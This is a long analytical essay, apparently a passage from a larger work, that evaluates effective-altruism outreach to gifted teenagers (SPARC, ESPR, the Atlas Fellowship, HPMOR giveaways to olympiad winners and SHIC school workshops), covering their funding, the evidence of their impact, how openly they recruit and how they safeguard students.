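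In 2016 and 2017 SPARC ran more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Steinhardt taught machine learning, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught optimisation, and Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". Zhang thought that these students usually needed social skills more than extra mathematics, so he taught social skills and sometimes led improvisation games. In 2017 SPARC made half of the classes optional, but students still filled them. The founders decided that conversations after class were often more useful than the class itself, and scheduled time for them.

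The 2026 curriculum is similar. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, people who have worked at organisations that train safety researchers teach AI safety, and other classes cover topology and statistics. There is also a "Fermithon", a contest in Fermi estimation, which means building a rough answer from numbers one can guess. For example, a student could estimate how many piano lessons a city's children take each week by multiplying the number of children by the share who learn the piano, assuming one lesson each. Students who also state how sure they are can check whether they are overconfident. If they give ten ranges and are 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true answer.

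SPARC also encourages students to run projects. Past groups have built a zip line to carry food between two buildings and what SPARC calls the largest origami dragon in the world.

The organisers say little about what alumni did afterwards. SPARC mentions valuable companies and notable research. Davey names AlphaSheets, a spreadsheet for finance that some alumni founded, and a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley. Neither gives the number of alumni who went into AI safety.

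### What SPARC's funders hoped for

SPARC's funders were more interested in AI safety than these accounts suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on dangers from powerful technologies, gave SPARC a three-year grant in 2015. The project summary proposed a camp for extraordinarily gifted school students "such as competitors from the International Mathematics Olympiad". It would teach them about AI, common errors of judgement, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration". The reasoning was that AI is more likely to turn out well if the people who build it are thoughtful and careful, so somebody should reach the next generation of researchers early.

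Open Philanthropy followed in 2016 with a grant to SPARC of $304,000 over two years. It was especially interested in the possibility that students would learn about effective altruism and the risks of advanced AI. It acknowledged that SPARC's impact was hard to assess, because the camp was young and its students were still at school. It therefore based its decision largely on its high opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' obvious talent.

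This was a reasonable basis for a small grant, but it is little evidence of what the camp did for its students. The students could have been just as talented, and the teachers just as admirable, if the camp had changed nobody's plans. The funder's opinion of the instructors was also not independent of the cause, since the funder counted their interest in effective altruism in the camp's favour.

Much of the grant was meant to save the instructors' time. SPARC had spent about $90,000 in 2015 and had no full-time staff. All its leading figures except Salamon were unpaid, and Christiano and Steinhardt were handling logistics when they could have been doing research. Open Philanthropy wanted SPARC to hire a logistics manager, hold events for alumni and build up some savings. If Christiano's time was as valuable as the funder believed, the time saved might have justified the grant even if the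 programme influenced no students.

Open Philanthropy also listed five questions to ask SPARC later: who had become logistics manager, who supervised that person, what SPARC had achieved as a result, how much time the instructors had saved, and how corporate fundraising had gone. None was about what the students did after the camp. By 2016 a seventeen-year-old from the first camp was about twenty-one, so SPARC could at least have asked its oldest alumni what they were studying and planned to do.

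In 2022 Open Philanthropy still wrote only that SPARC "could encourage" students to pursue ideas related to effective altruism and catastrophic risk. Two years later it made an "exit grant" of $180,000, a term funders usually use for a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other money. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) gives no reason for the grant.

SPARC is now a separate registered charity, and it scheduled its 2026 camp for 22 July to 1 August at California State University East Bay. It estimates that the camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or up to about $5,000 a student. When it appealed for more funding, it had $120,000 from trading firms, and the organisers said they would like to avoid having these firms as their only sponsors. SPARC began partly as a way to interest mathematicians in AI safety, and the trading firms it now depends on compete for the same students.

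### ESPR

SPARC's European version began in 2016 as EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $120,000 for an eight-day pilot with 10 instructors and roughly 20 students, and thought the camp would probably not go ahead that year without the money. The $120,000 was part of a grant of just over $1 million to CFAR. Open Philanthropy considered CFAR's management below its usual standard for grantees, but made the grant because it thought CFAR had already brought talented people into work on AI risk. It also hoped that more money would improve the charity's management.

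This time the funder did plan to ask about the students, but only whether they were a good group and had enjoyed themselves. It also wanted to know whether SPARC's instructors thought the pilot had succeeded. For CFAR's adult workshops, by contrast, it asked how many people had changed their plans and which changes mattered most.

The camp took the name ESPR in 2017. Two years later it got a new director and moved its operations to a new organisation in Czechia, according to ESPR's *FAQ*. It now belongs to FABRIC, a non-profit in Prague that runs several camps a year in Europe and Asia, including WARP, which it shares with SPARC.

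ESPR takes about 30 students and a dozen staff to a sixteenth-century country house in Somerset, England. The sessions cover subjects such as game theory, cryptography, information theory, judgement under uncertainty, communication and AI. Students can also teach sessions, and one group persuaded the physicist Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk. Past students include IMO gold medallists, according to EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*. Several former students now at Cambridge have recommended the camp, according to *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, an entry in Homerton College's list of resources.

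Davey describes ESPR, a ten-day camp, as explicitly focused on AI risk, but the organisers describe it much more broadly. In *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, an earlier call for applicants, they wrote that they wanted to run the kind of camp they would have enjoyed as teenagers. The list of subjects fits the organisers' description better, and a former student who first went at 17 has written that the camp did not strongly emphasise effective altruism.

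FABRIC now runs a second camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), for students particularly interested in AI. It teaches how current AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind, and how the two relate. In *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, FABRIC offered ESPR to students aged 16 to 19 from 26 July to 5 August, and PAIR to those aged 16 to 21 from 22 August to 1 September. Both camps were free and offered help with travel.

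Open Philanthropy had given ESPR $510,000 by July 2022. It later added $4,715,000, which it said would also pay for a London residency for former students. It listed this grant under its work to grow the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. ESPR now says its money comes from Carina Initiatives, another philanthropic funder.

FABRIC and ESPR have almost 400 alumni between them. The great majority are still at university or younger, so it would not mean much if few of them had become safety researchers. ESPR says that the alumni compose music, found companies, do research on AI, write science fiction and prove new theorems.

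### The Atlas Fellowship

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started the Atlas Fellowship in 2022. It offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from around the world a free summer programme and a $50,000 scholarship (Von Arx, 2022, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*). Anyone who nominated a successful applicant could earn $500. The money came from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Von Arx wrote that many of the world's problems lack talented people to work on them, while much of the talent is still at school, "rowing to get into Harvard".

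Atlas asked more of applicants than most scholarships do. In 2023 the first stage took up to an hour, the second took two to five hours of written answers, and interviews followed. In one early question, Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has a certain gene, Aisha and Darius do not, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anybody who has the gene analysing somebody who does not? The answer is yes, though many people say there is no way to tell. If Carmen lacks the gene, Brett is analysing someone without it. If she has it, she is analysing Darius, who lacks it. Solving the puzzle takes the patience to check both cases, but no advanced mathematics.

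The organisers looked for applicants with intellectual ability, curiosity, initiative and a willingness to change their minds. They counted olympiad medals, research, ambitious projects and high scores in university entrance tests as evidence of ability. In 2022, applicants also had to analyse an essay on AI risk.

Sources differ slightly on how many students took part in the Atlas Fellowship. Atlas reports on its website, including in its *November 2023 Update* (2023), that five programmes in 2022 had 111 students from 18 countries. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, gives 106, in groups of 8 to 31. Lumiere Education, a company that sells courses to school students, says Atlas chose 128 fellows from more than 7,000 applicants, or 1.8%. Some of those chosen may not have attended. The applicant figure is the least reliable, because Lumiere has no evident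 connection to Atlas.

Atlas held four of its five programmes in Berkeley and the other in England. Over eleven days, students practised estimation and probabilistic reasoning, and discussed global poverty, economic institutions and the risks of advanced AI. One question on the website was when a language model would win gold at the IMO.

*High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the announcement for 2023, reports a satisfaction score of 9 out of 10 at the end of the programme and again several months later. More than 80% of students answered these anonymous surveys. The median student reported using techniques from the programme about once a week, up from about once a month before it. One technique was to look for the "crux" of a disagreement, a claim that would change somebody's mind if it were false. The organisers thought the programme had been fairly transformative for about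 30% of students, though they said this was subjective, and the estimate covers changes ranging from learning to program faster to making close friends.

A few students described what they did next. One helped write a proposal for an international agency to verify AI, as part of a report for the United Nations' disaster risk office. This work is close to what the funders wanted, but Atlas chose to display the story on its website, and there is no similar account for most of the other students.

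### The argument over $50,000

In February 2023 a former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected, writing as Sparcalum, asked why teenagers needed so much money in *Why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*. Sparcalum pointed out that SPARC and ESPR had attracted similar students for years without paying them. The scholarships, the smaller prizes for finalists and a $1 million fund for projects came to $6.74 million before accommodation and flights. Sparcalum put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 a student.

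Impala's figures suggest that this was not far off. Atlas spent $2.9 million on the five programmes of 2022, or about $27,000 for each of the 106 students. That sum cannot include the full scholarships, which at $50,000 each would have cost $5.3 million. Adding them brings the total to about $77,000 per student.

Several fellows defended the scholarship money. Some said it would let them take a year out or work unpaid on a project, and one expected to owe about $150,000 after a degree at a leading university even with the scholarship. That fellow also cited a poll in which only 7 of the 50 to 60 fellows who answered said their parents were already paying for everything. Sparcalum replied that the poll also asked whether a full scholarship would help, which people would have little reason to deny.

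The Perse School, a private school in Cambridge, sent four pupils to Atlas in 2022, about one in 28 of all the students, according to *Atlas Fellowship*, an article in a school publication. This suggests that a worldwide search for hidden talent was selecting some students who were already well supported, though it does not show that Atlas students were mostly rich.

The best argument for the large prize came from a fellow who later worked for Atlas, who said it gave thousands of applicants a reason to read the essay on AI risk closely and construct a careful counterargument, when many olympiad students had probably never thought seriously about the subject. If so, Atlas reached far more people through its application form than through its camp. But a teenager who studies an argument for a chance at $50,000 may stop thinking about it after being rejected.

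Other complaints shrank on inspection. A rumoured $10,000 coffee table turned out to have cost about $2,200.

For 2023, Atlas cut the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000, which saved as much as $4 million a year with up to 100 places. The organisers' announcements do not compare the applicants in the two years. Such a comparison would help anyone planning a similar programme judge how much talent the extra $40,000 had attracted.

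In November 2023 Vollmer announced that the Atlas Fellowship would close, and gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funders were no longer likely to support that. The programme had helped talented students pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. Because AI was advancing so quickly, he and other staff also thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

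The second reason is the most informative, because organisers rarely volunteer that a programme fell short. Vollmer did not publish the evaluation behind his judgement, so it is hard to say how far short Atlas fell. The third reason is a problem for school outreach in general, since a sixteen-year-old still needs years of study. Atlas has continued to pay the scholarships it promised, sending former students $688,100 in 2024.

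### The grants

The table lists the grants from Open Philanthropy to the three programmes, apart from smaller ones to ESPR before 2022.

| Date | Programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 over two years |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC pilot | $120,000 |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
| March 2022 | Atlas | $5,000,000 |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 over two years |
| After July 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 |
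| December 2022 | Atlas | $1,800,000 |
| 2023 | Atlas | $2,000,000 |
| August 2024 | SPARC (exit grant) | $180,000 |

EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* reports a further $5 million for Atlas from the FTX Future Fund. This brings the two funders' total to nearly $14 million for a programme that lasted less than two years, about eight times what Open Philanthropy gave SPARC over eight years.

Open Philanthropy gave about nine-tenths of its money for the three programmes in 2022 or later. By then SPARC had been running for ten years, long enough for its first students to have finished their degrees. Yet the short public notes for these grants contain no results. For the first Atlas grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme was "aimed at helping these students pursue highly impactful careers". It described the second and third in much the same way. The funding grew enormously without a fuller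 published justification, though Open Philanthropy's staff may well have seen better evidence in private.

### Recruiting people who are still at school

The adults who run these camps want to advance a cause, and they invite sixteen-year-olds, often from other countries, to live with them for ten days at no charge. Many parents would want to know more before agreeing to this.

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, argued for outreach to teenagers. He thought effective altruists had become too pessimistic about it because earlier attempts had failed. Those attempts had consisted of short talks to unselected pupils, which he thought would fail with university students too. SPARC and ESPR chose talented students and spent much longer with them, and he knew that a decent number of their alumni had gone on to work on important problems. He gave no figure,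 and one reader replied that data from SPARC might change their mind but they hadn't seen any.

Shlegeris accepted that younger recruits take longer to become useful. If work loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, then somebody recruited at the start of high school is worth

*0.9⁴ ≈ 66%*

as much as somebody recruited at the start of university, four years later. He thought that school students might be about 35% cheaper to recruit, which would cancel the loss. Atlas spent far more than that allows.

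Shlegeris listed as an advantage that younger people might be easier to "convert" because they have lower standards for whether somebody is knowledgeable or interesting. This is also a good reason to worry, since a weak argument from a confident adult is more likely to persuade them. Several readers objected to the word "convert", and one thought it especially dangerous when talking about school students. Shlegeris replied that it was ordinary marketing language, and another reader thought people should laugh at the complaint.

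#### Are the organisers open about their aims?

The organisers say they do not try to change students' values. Zhang told Davey that SPARC has many conversations about effective altruism, "but we don't push the students to become EA". Atlas went further in its 2023 announcement, saying that it selected students for rationality, intelligence and initiative rather than agreement with its values, and that it aimed to support their intellectual development rather than change their career plans.

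Open Philanthropy paid for Atlas to enlarge the community of people who work on catastrophic risk. A funder can hope for this result even if the organisers leave it to chance. But organisers who need their grants renewed have a reason to care about what the funder hopes for, whatever they write in an announcement.

It is fair to judge these programmes by what students and parents could learn before applying. Atlas does rather well. Its website named Open Philanthropy as the funder and listed existential risks and advanced AI among its subjects, and the organisers said openly that effective altruism had inspired them. The front page of SPARC's 2026 website mentions quantitative skills, cognitive science and clear thinking but not AI safety, which features in its appeal to donors. ESPR's answers for applicants mention AI as one topic among many and name the current funder. Nobody is hiding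 anything, since the grant pages are public, but few seventeen-year-olds read them. One sentence telling applicants who funds the programme and what the funder hopes to achieve would solve most of this problem.

#### Pressure without pushing

An instructor can put pressure on a student without meaning to. These camps take teenagers away from home and surround them with clever, friendly people they want to impress. The private conversations that SPARC's founders valued so highly are probably both the best part of the camp and the part where an admired adult's opinion influences students most.

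One reader of Shlegeris's post pointed out that good students often work hard to make authority figures like them. They may therefore endorse an instructor's views enthusiastically without holding them very strongly, and the instructor may overestimate the camp's success. This makes any survey on the last day less reliable. Atlas sensibly asked students again months later, anonymously, although a student can remain very satisfied with a camp that didn't influence them.

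Shlegeris worried about the effects of strong influence. He had seen people lose interest in intellectual hobbies after joining effective altruism, such as someone who gives up recreational mathematics to study AI safety, and he worried that a teenager who does this early might become a worse thinker. He also feared that thinking about AI risk could disorient young people more than adults, and that the community around "rationality", the study of how to reason better, could leave them isolated or less willing to work for good grades. He wrote that it occasionally seemed to really mess people up. He did not think any of these dangers was decisive.

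The former ESPR student who first went at 17 had a very positive experience and expected to do more good in life because of it. But the student also knew others who had pretty negative experiences, mostly because of the rationality side of the camp, and felt uneasy about outreach to school pupils. This is only one person's account, but someone who liked the camp had no obvious reason to invent the complaints.

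Parents, churches and trading firms also influence teenagers, as defenders of the camps often point out, and it would be strange to let Jane Street sponsor a camp but forbid a charity to do so. But few of these influences ask a student to reconsider which problem matters most in the world and then plan a career around the answer. Evan Chen's worry about students who already feel obliged to choose the most important work applies here too. The camps can reduce the pressure by inviting speakers who disagree about AI risk, and by asking students to argue against it, as Atlas did in its application.

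#### Safeguarding

The most serious complaint concerns student safety. Shlegeris gave the risk of abuse at residential programmes one line near the end of his post. A reader replied that it deserved much more, because ESPR had failed to protect students from somebody later credibly accused of serious abuse. The reader cited CFAR's own account of the case, but did not say that this person harmed any student at the camp. The reader called the track record terrible, given that there were only two such programmes at the time. The reader thought nobody should expand this kind of outreach without strong assurance that the organisers had learned from the failure.

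ESPR's operations moved to a different organisation in 2019. ESPR now tells parents that a member of the team meets every minor at the airport and that some staff are certified in first aid and crisis intervention. It does not accept anyone under 16, because of the venue's rules. Its information for parents invites those who are worried to contact the organisers, but does not mention background checks on staff or anyone outside the organisation to whom a student could complain. ESPR may have both. Parents should ask before their child flies to another country, because a student who has a problem with an admired instructor may not want to report it to that instructor's friends.

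Parents can also object to what their children decide afterwards. One of Shlegeris's readers imagined parents protesting at the school or on social media because their teenager had given away pocket money, changed career plans or wanted to move abroad after a camp. The reader presented this mainly as a danger to the movement's reputation, but it is also a reason to involve parents early, since the children go home to them after the camp. This is easier to forget when places are free, because parents who are not paying have less reason to ask what the camp is for.

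## Giving books to olympiad winners

A book costs far less than a place at a camp, and a student who dislikes it can stop reading. Two separate projects aimed to give olympiad contestants printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR). In 2019 a fund granted Mikhail Yagudin $28,000 to hand out the novel at two international contests. Mikhail Samin raised money from the Russian public to print 21,000 copies in Russian, and has sent copies to about 1,500 olympiad winners. The two projects are easy to confuse, and in 2025 a critic attacked Samin for wasting a grant he had never received.

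### The grant of 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and gives them to projects meant to improve the distant future, many of them about AI. In April 2019 it recommended grants worth $923,150, including Yagudin's. According to his application, a group called EA Russia had oral agreements with the organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in Saint Petersburg to give the novel to medallists. The group could also add a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality from CFAR. The fund later explained that the books would go to everyone who took part, about 650 people, which works out at $43 each. (It loosely called all of them medallists.)

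Oliver Habryka, the fund member who wrote the case for the grant, considered how the novel affects readers, whether contestants were the right people to receive it, and whether the team could carry out the project. He judged the novel's effects from his own observations and his view of how people learn to reason. He thought contestants were very promising because, in his view, olympiads select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and contestants are young enough to change their plans. He had also found the students at SPARC events altruistic and ambitious, and he expected the wider olympiad culture to be somewhat similar. That expectation was optimistic, because SPARC's students had applied for a camp about reasoning and most IMO contestants had not.

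Habryka also wrote that anyone trying to change the course of a minor's life should respect their autonomy and avoid putting social pressure on them. He expected the olympiads' organisers, who would hand out the books, to have the experience to do this safely.

He considered the team the weakest part of the case. He did not know Yagudin, and nobody had strongly endorsed him. He was reassured that the team was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind the Russian edition of the novel. But Samin, who ran that edition, says there was no such coordination and that he was surprised to learn of the grant. If Samin is right, an email to him before the decision would have revealed the mistake.

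### The dispute over evidence

Habryka divided one critic's lengthy objections into four claims: the fund should require strong evidence that outsiders can check; contestants who receive the novel are unlikely to start working on the long-term future or join effective altruism because of it; EA Russia had promised the books before it had the money; and a fund that takes such risks should not present itself as the obvious place to donate.

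Habryka had already written that he was trying to give his real reasons, even when others would have been easier to defend in public. He was unusually candid, and he published far more explanation than Open Philanthropy did for its much larger grants to the Atlas Fellowship. But donors could not check his observations of HPMOR's readers, so they could not tell whether he was right about the grant.

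A rough calculation helps to show how much evidence the fund needed. If one additional recruit is worth $150,000, the threshold that Open Philanthropy gave its advisers for the 2020 survey, the grant needed to produce

*$28,000 ÷ $150,000 ≈ 0.19 recruits*

to pay for itself, or about one for every 3,500 contestants. No follow-up of 650 people could detect an effect that small, so the critic could not reasonably expect proof that the books would change careers. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any present for 650 clever teenagers, because anybody can guess that one in 3,500 will respond. The fund could have asked for evidence about something easier to measure, such as how many contestants finished the book and what they looked up afterwards.

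Other readers suggested cheaper ways to reach the same people. HPMOR is free online, and one reader proposed printing only the first volume and spending the rest of the money on an audio version and a guide to what to do next, so that the $28,000 would not go to books that sat unread. Habryka replied that a full set makes a more impressive prize. He thought that more people would give up if they had to visit a website or send an email to continue than if they received a dauntingly long book. He had also lent his own printed copies to at least five people, and thought that perhaps one of them would have read the novel if he had sent only a link.

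If he is right that print gets five times as many readers, and if 5% of contestants would read the novel from a link (an invented figure), a link would produce about 33 readers and the printed sets about 163. The $28,000 would then buy 130 more readers, at about $215 each. The real ratio was probably smaller than five, because people feel some obligation to read a book that a friend has lent them, but contestants feel no such obligation to read a prize.

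Habryka preferred mathematics olympiads to other contests partly because SPARC and ESPR already existed for students who wanted more after reading the book. This argument holds only for the few students who could get a place.

### What became of the books

The girls' olympiad took place that same April, too soon to test different versions of the gift there. There was plenty of time before the IMO, and Yagudin promised to take the suggestions into account. For example, he could have given half the national teams the full set and the other half the first volume with a link to the rest, then asked both groups how far they had read.

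Because of the pandemic, the organisers of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) moved it from July to September and ran it remotely, with students sitting the papers in their own countries. IMO records show that 616 contestants from 105 countries took part. Samin later wrongly wrote that the contest was cancelled, and said that the grantees should therefore have returned most of the money.

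The books could not be handed out in Saint Petersburg as planned. Posting them would have been expensive, judging by the $40 to $100 Samin later quoted for sending one copy of his own edition out of Russia. At that price, postage alone could have used up the whole $43 per contestant. Neither the fund nor Yagudin seems to have published how many books reached contestants at either olympiad, or whether any money was returned. Samin had no part in the grant, so his comment about a refund is a guess.

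### The Russian edition

Samin, who now runs two small AI safety charities, says his campaign raised more money than any other in the history of Russian crowdfunding. Each of the 21,000 copies is a set of three hardbacks of about 630 pages. According to his project's page on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, he wanted to spread the novel's effective altruist ideas, and the campaign led hundreds of thousands of people to read the novel online. He says effective altruist funders did not pay for any of the printing.

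About 11,000 copies went to the people who had paid for them. In December 2022 Samin began sending the remaining copies to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. A few weeks later, in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he asked readers for more ideas. He couldn't sell the books, because of copyright, or swap them for donations to foreign charities, because Russian residents could no longer send money abroad. He was also in a hurry because Russia had just banned many mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and he did not know whether the law would apply to the novel.

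| Date | Copies sent to olympiad winners | Copies sent to libraries | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2022 | 400 | not given | 8,000–9,000 |
| August 2024 | 1,400 | over 1,000 | over 7,000 |
| January 2025 | about 1,500 | 2,126 | 6,000 |
| May 2026 | not given | not given | 5,500 |

Samin had hoped for 800 to 1,000 requests from impressive students and got more. But the stock fell by only about 500 copies between January 2025 and May 2026. At that pace, the remaining books would last well over ten years.

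In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin puts the average cost of delivery at about $5 a copy. At that price, the amount Atlas spent on one student in 2022 would cover delivery of the novel to about 15,000 people, excluding printing. When the crowdfunded money ran out, Samin and his colleagues paid for the deliveries themselves.

The recipients include more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics. They make up about 4% of the list, and most of the others won prizes in national contests or other sciences. But Russia can send only ten students a year to those two olympiads, so Samin has probably reached a large share of its recent medallists. No other outreach project described so far has reached as large a share of one country's top contestants.

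He has also tried to reach students who did not win. A volunteer wrote a small hacking puzzle for finalists in the national cybersecurity olympiad who had not won, and sent the novel to those who solved it. Samin has given copies to participants in the summer conference of the Tournament of Towns, a mathematics contest. One reader thought this contest suits clever children from remote places better than the national olympiad does. Another reader suggested leaving copies in hotels and restaurants, but a book that is available everywhere no longer feels like a prize.

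### Nobody to follow up

In Samin's plan, talented students would read the novel, lend it to friends and absorb some of its values. He would then email them about effective altruism and 80,000 Hours' career advice, which volunteers were translating into Russian. Some would then join the movement and choose a cause.

The second half of this plan hardly happened. In January 2025 Samin wrote in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that he could email all 1,500 recipients, but that he and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were too busy to do anything with them. The only message anyone had sent advertised the Atlas Fellowship to some recipients who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows.

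He asked for a Russian-speaking researcher to go through the medallists, send the promising ones a short summary of the risks from AI, and offer them a call. He argued that for most researchers this would be slightly more useful than their next piece of technical work. Half an hour with each of the 60 medallists would take about 30 hours, less than one working week. After years of printing and posting books, the project could not get that much of a researcher's time. More than a year later, Samin was still asking readers what to do with these people.

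The obstacle was finding the right person, not money. The work needed someone who spoke Russian, understood the arguments well enough to discuss them with a clever sceptic, and was willing to stop doing something else. Samin could not easily have gone to meet the students himself, because he is a former opposition activist and thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he visited Russia.

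### Is it recruitment or a present?

One reader thought picking out and recruiting gifted people sounded like a "cult tactic". Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what he thought was probably humanity's most important problem, and to be able to work on it if they decided to.

That is a reasonable aim, and a novel puts much less pressure on a teenager than ten days with admired adults. But Samin weakens the reply a little by writing that it could be valuable to "alignment-pill" the winners, slang for convincing someone that the danger from AI is real and urgent. He also prefers to give books directly to students because that gives him their contact details. Somebody who fills in a form for a free novel has not necessarily asked to hear about a cause. Adding a line to the form about who is paying, why, and what emails will follow could fix this. Calls to students who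 are still at school would need more care, because in Samin's project adults contact children without going through an olympiad organiser.

Two former IMO medallists disagreed about whether the plan would work. One doubted that olympiad medallists were a useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential researchers. The other had gone into AI safety partly because of reading the novel ten years earlier, and called the plan extremely reasonable.

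As evidence, Samin says that nearly everyone of Russian origin who now works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He also mentions a gold medallist in informatics who had recently contacted him and was working through ARENA, a training course for safety researchers. The first claim may be roughly true of the people he knows, though the novel has a much smaller role in surveys of the wider movement. It also leaves out readers who went on to do something else. Anyone who joined the field ten years after reading the novel read it long before Samin sent his first copy to a winner, so such cases are evidence that the novel influenced people but don't show that the gifts did.

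### Ten out of ten

On 1 May 2026 Samin published *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, a very short post whose one finding was that over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. He had given Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to the project's statistics and asked it to make a web page of the results, and he warned that details on the page other than the data might be wrong. The post does not give the number of replies or the response rate, or mention any question about AI risk.

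The response rate could greatly affect what the ratings show about recipients as a whole. If 1,000 of 1,500 recipients replied and 550 gave the book top marks, more than a third of all recipients loved it. If only 150 replied and 80 gave it top marks, the project can be sure of this for only about one recipient in twenty. People who gave up after fifty pages are less likely to reply, and those who do reply may rate the book generously because it was a gift.

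Samin says that all the winners who received a copy had asked for it, usually after seeing praise from science writers and literary critics, and that some had already read it. Someone who reads a novel, likes it and then asks for a printed copy will naturally rate it highly. The gift probably changed very little for that person, though it gave Samin their address.

The rating shows that at least some winners read the books and enjoyed them very much. This eases the worry that the books would go unread, and counts against the idea that gifted science students would find a story about a boy wizard silly. But the rating is not a good guide to how the 650 contestants in the 2019 plan would have responded, because they were to receive the book whether or not they wanted it.

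Winners can enjoy the novel without taking the dangers of AI seriously. Samin thinks most of its effect comes from drawing people towards related ideas. Requests for *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about how to keep advanced AI under human control, are a better sign of interest in AI. About 250 of the first 400 winners also asked for it. Some of them will have done so because it was free. Even so, about 60% of this group received a book that explains the risk.

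Samin has published no figures on how many recipients came to take the risk seriously or how many entered relevant work. The only individuals he mentions are the informatics medallist and the Atlas fellows. Nobody has compared the recipients with similar students who got no book, so we don't know how much difference the books made.

Such a comparison would now be hard to make for the books, but easy for the follow-up, which has not happened yet. Samin could split the 1,500 names at random, offer calls to one half first, and ask both halves the same questions a year later. Too few people would go into AI safety for careers to be a good measure. If 11 people in one half and 4 in the other did so, the difference could still be chance. A more useful measure would be how many had finished *Human Compatible*, had applied for a course such as ARENA, or could give the best argument against worrying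 about AI at all.

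## Online courses and school programmes open to more students

Olympiad camps and free books mostly reach students who have already been selected. Other organisers visited ordinary classrooms or ran online courses that any teenager could apply to. They reached far more people, but very few of the pupils in the classrooms wanted to hear more.

### Workshops in ordinary schools

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) started in 2016 as a project of Rethink Charity, an effective altruism organisation. SHIC taught pupils, mostly aged 16 to 18, to compare charities, causes and careers. Its online course covered world poverty, animal welfare and several catastrophic risks, including AI.

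SHIC first asked 11 university students to start groups in schools, but no groups formed. It then asked pupils to lead clubs. Low, a former teacher who managed SHIC and later compiled several organisers' reports on school outreach, writes that 98 pupils had a first video call with a mentor, but only 21 people filled in the survey at the end. The number who finished was probably higher, perhaps 84.

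In 2018 SHIC sent paid instructors into schools, mostly around Vancouver. Bullock and Low report in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that it ran 106 workshops for 2,580 students. Just over half the students had a single session of about 80 minutes, in which they compared a few charities, chose one to receive a donation, and heard the main ideas of effective altruism. The rest usually had three sessions. Teachers liked the workshops, and a quarter of the schools SHIC contacted booked one.

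The survey results were also encouraging. Bullock, Low and colleagues (2018) found in *Students for High-Impact Charity* that only one of the 325 students who named a charity before the workshop chose one that SHIC considered effective, compared with 84 of 131 afterwards. But the second survey came straight after a lesson that had mentioned such charities, so the result may show only that students remembered the lesson. There was no significant change in how many agreed that they planned a career that would do as much good as possible, perhaps because many had already agreed before the workshop.

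SHIC's most important test was whether students would come back. It emailed several hundred of them about advanced workshops (508 in one of its accounts, 392 in the other), and 17 expressed interest. Five came in November, about 1% of those invited on either count. Two of the five returned in December, on a cold, wet Sunday morning.

Bullock and Low suspected that email was a poor way to reach teenagers, that students were busy, and that they had been less interested than the surveys suggested. SHIC wound down its workshops in spring 2019 because it expected donors to lose interest and thought its staff could do more good on other projects. The poor attendance suggests that very few of these students would have gone on to years of study for the cause. Some readers objected that a lack of evidence does not prove failure, which is a fair point about careers, since these students were years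 away from a first job.

SHIC also avoided the term "effective altruism" in most of its teaching. The team did not want parents and teachers to worry that it was recruiting for a movement, or damage to the reputation of either SHIC or the movement to harm the other. One reader called this mildly dishonest. Avoiding the term also made the programme less effective, because interested students could not easily look up the ideas afterwards.

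### Longer contact with fewer students

Low had better results as a teacher at a private girls' school in New Zealand, where she taught 16-hour courses to 41 older pupils. Two stayed involved, and one of them switched from medicine to microbiology, hoping to work on global public health risks. Low thinks it helped that she already knew the girls and was still there when the course ended.

In Low's compilation, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours adds up the results of all the projects covered. By his count, more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join university groups or change careers when they otherwise would not have. He credited most of this to Low, and thought the total was poor compared with what a university group achieves.

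Mayer had also helped to run one of the largest projects, a yearly relay along the Australian coast by medical students who stopped at schools to talk about world poverty. They spoke to 35,000 people and gave away about 2,500 copies of Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, mostly to school pupils. They know of only two listeners whom the talks affected significantly, both university students. One was Peter McIntyre, who had already read the book and was giving away about 30% of his income. The runners hardly followed up with anyone, so they may have missed others. Still, their experience is discouraging for anyone who plans to hand out books without following up.

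Low concluded that none of this outreach had been an especially good use of resources. She advised anyone trying again to run a longer programme and to attract highly promising students with a strong brand, such as a link to an elite university. *EA outreach to high school competitors* follows her advice to seek promising students, and proposes approaching those who compete in science, logic, debate or philosophy. But it suggests that short contact might work best, which is hard to reconcile with the results in Vancouver, although the students there were not selected.

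### Leaf

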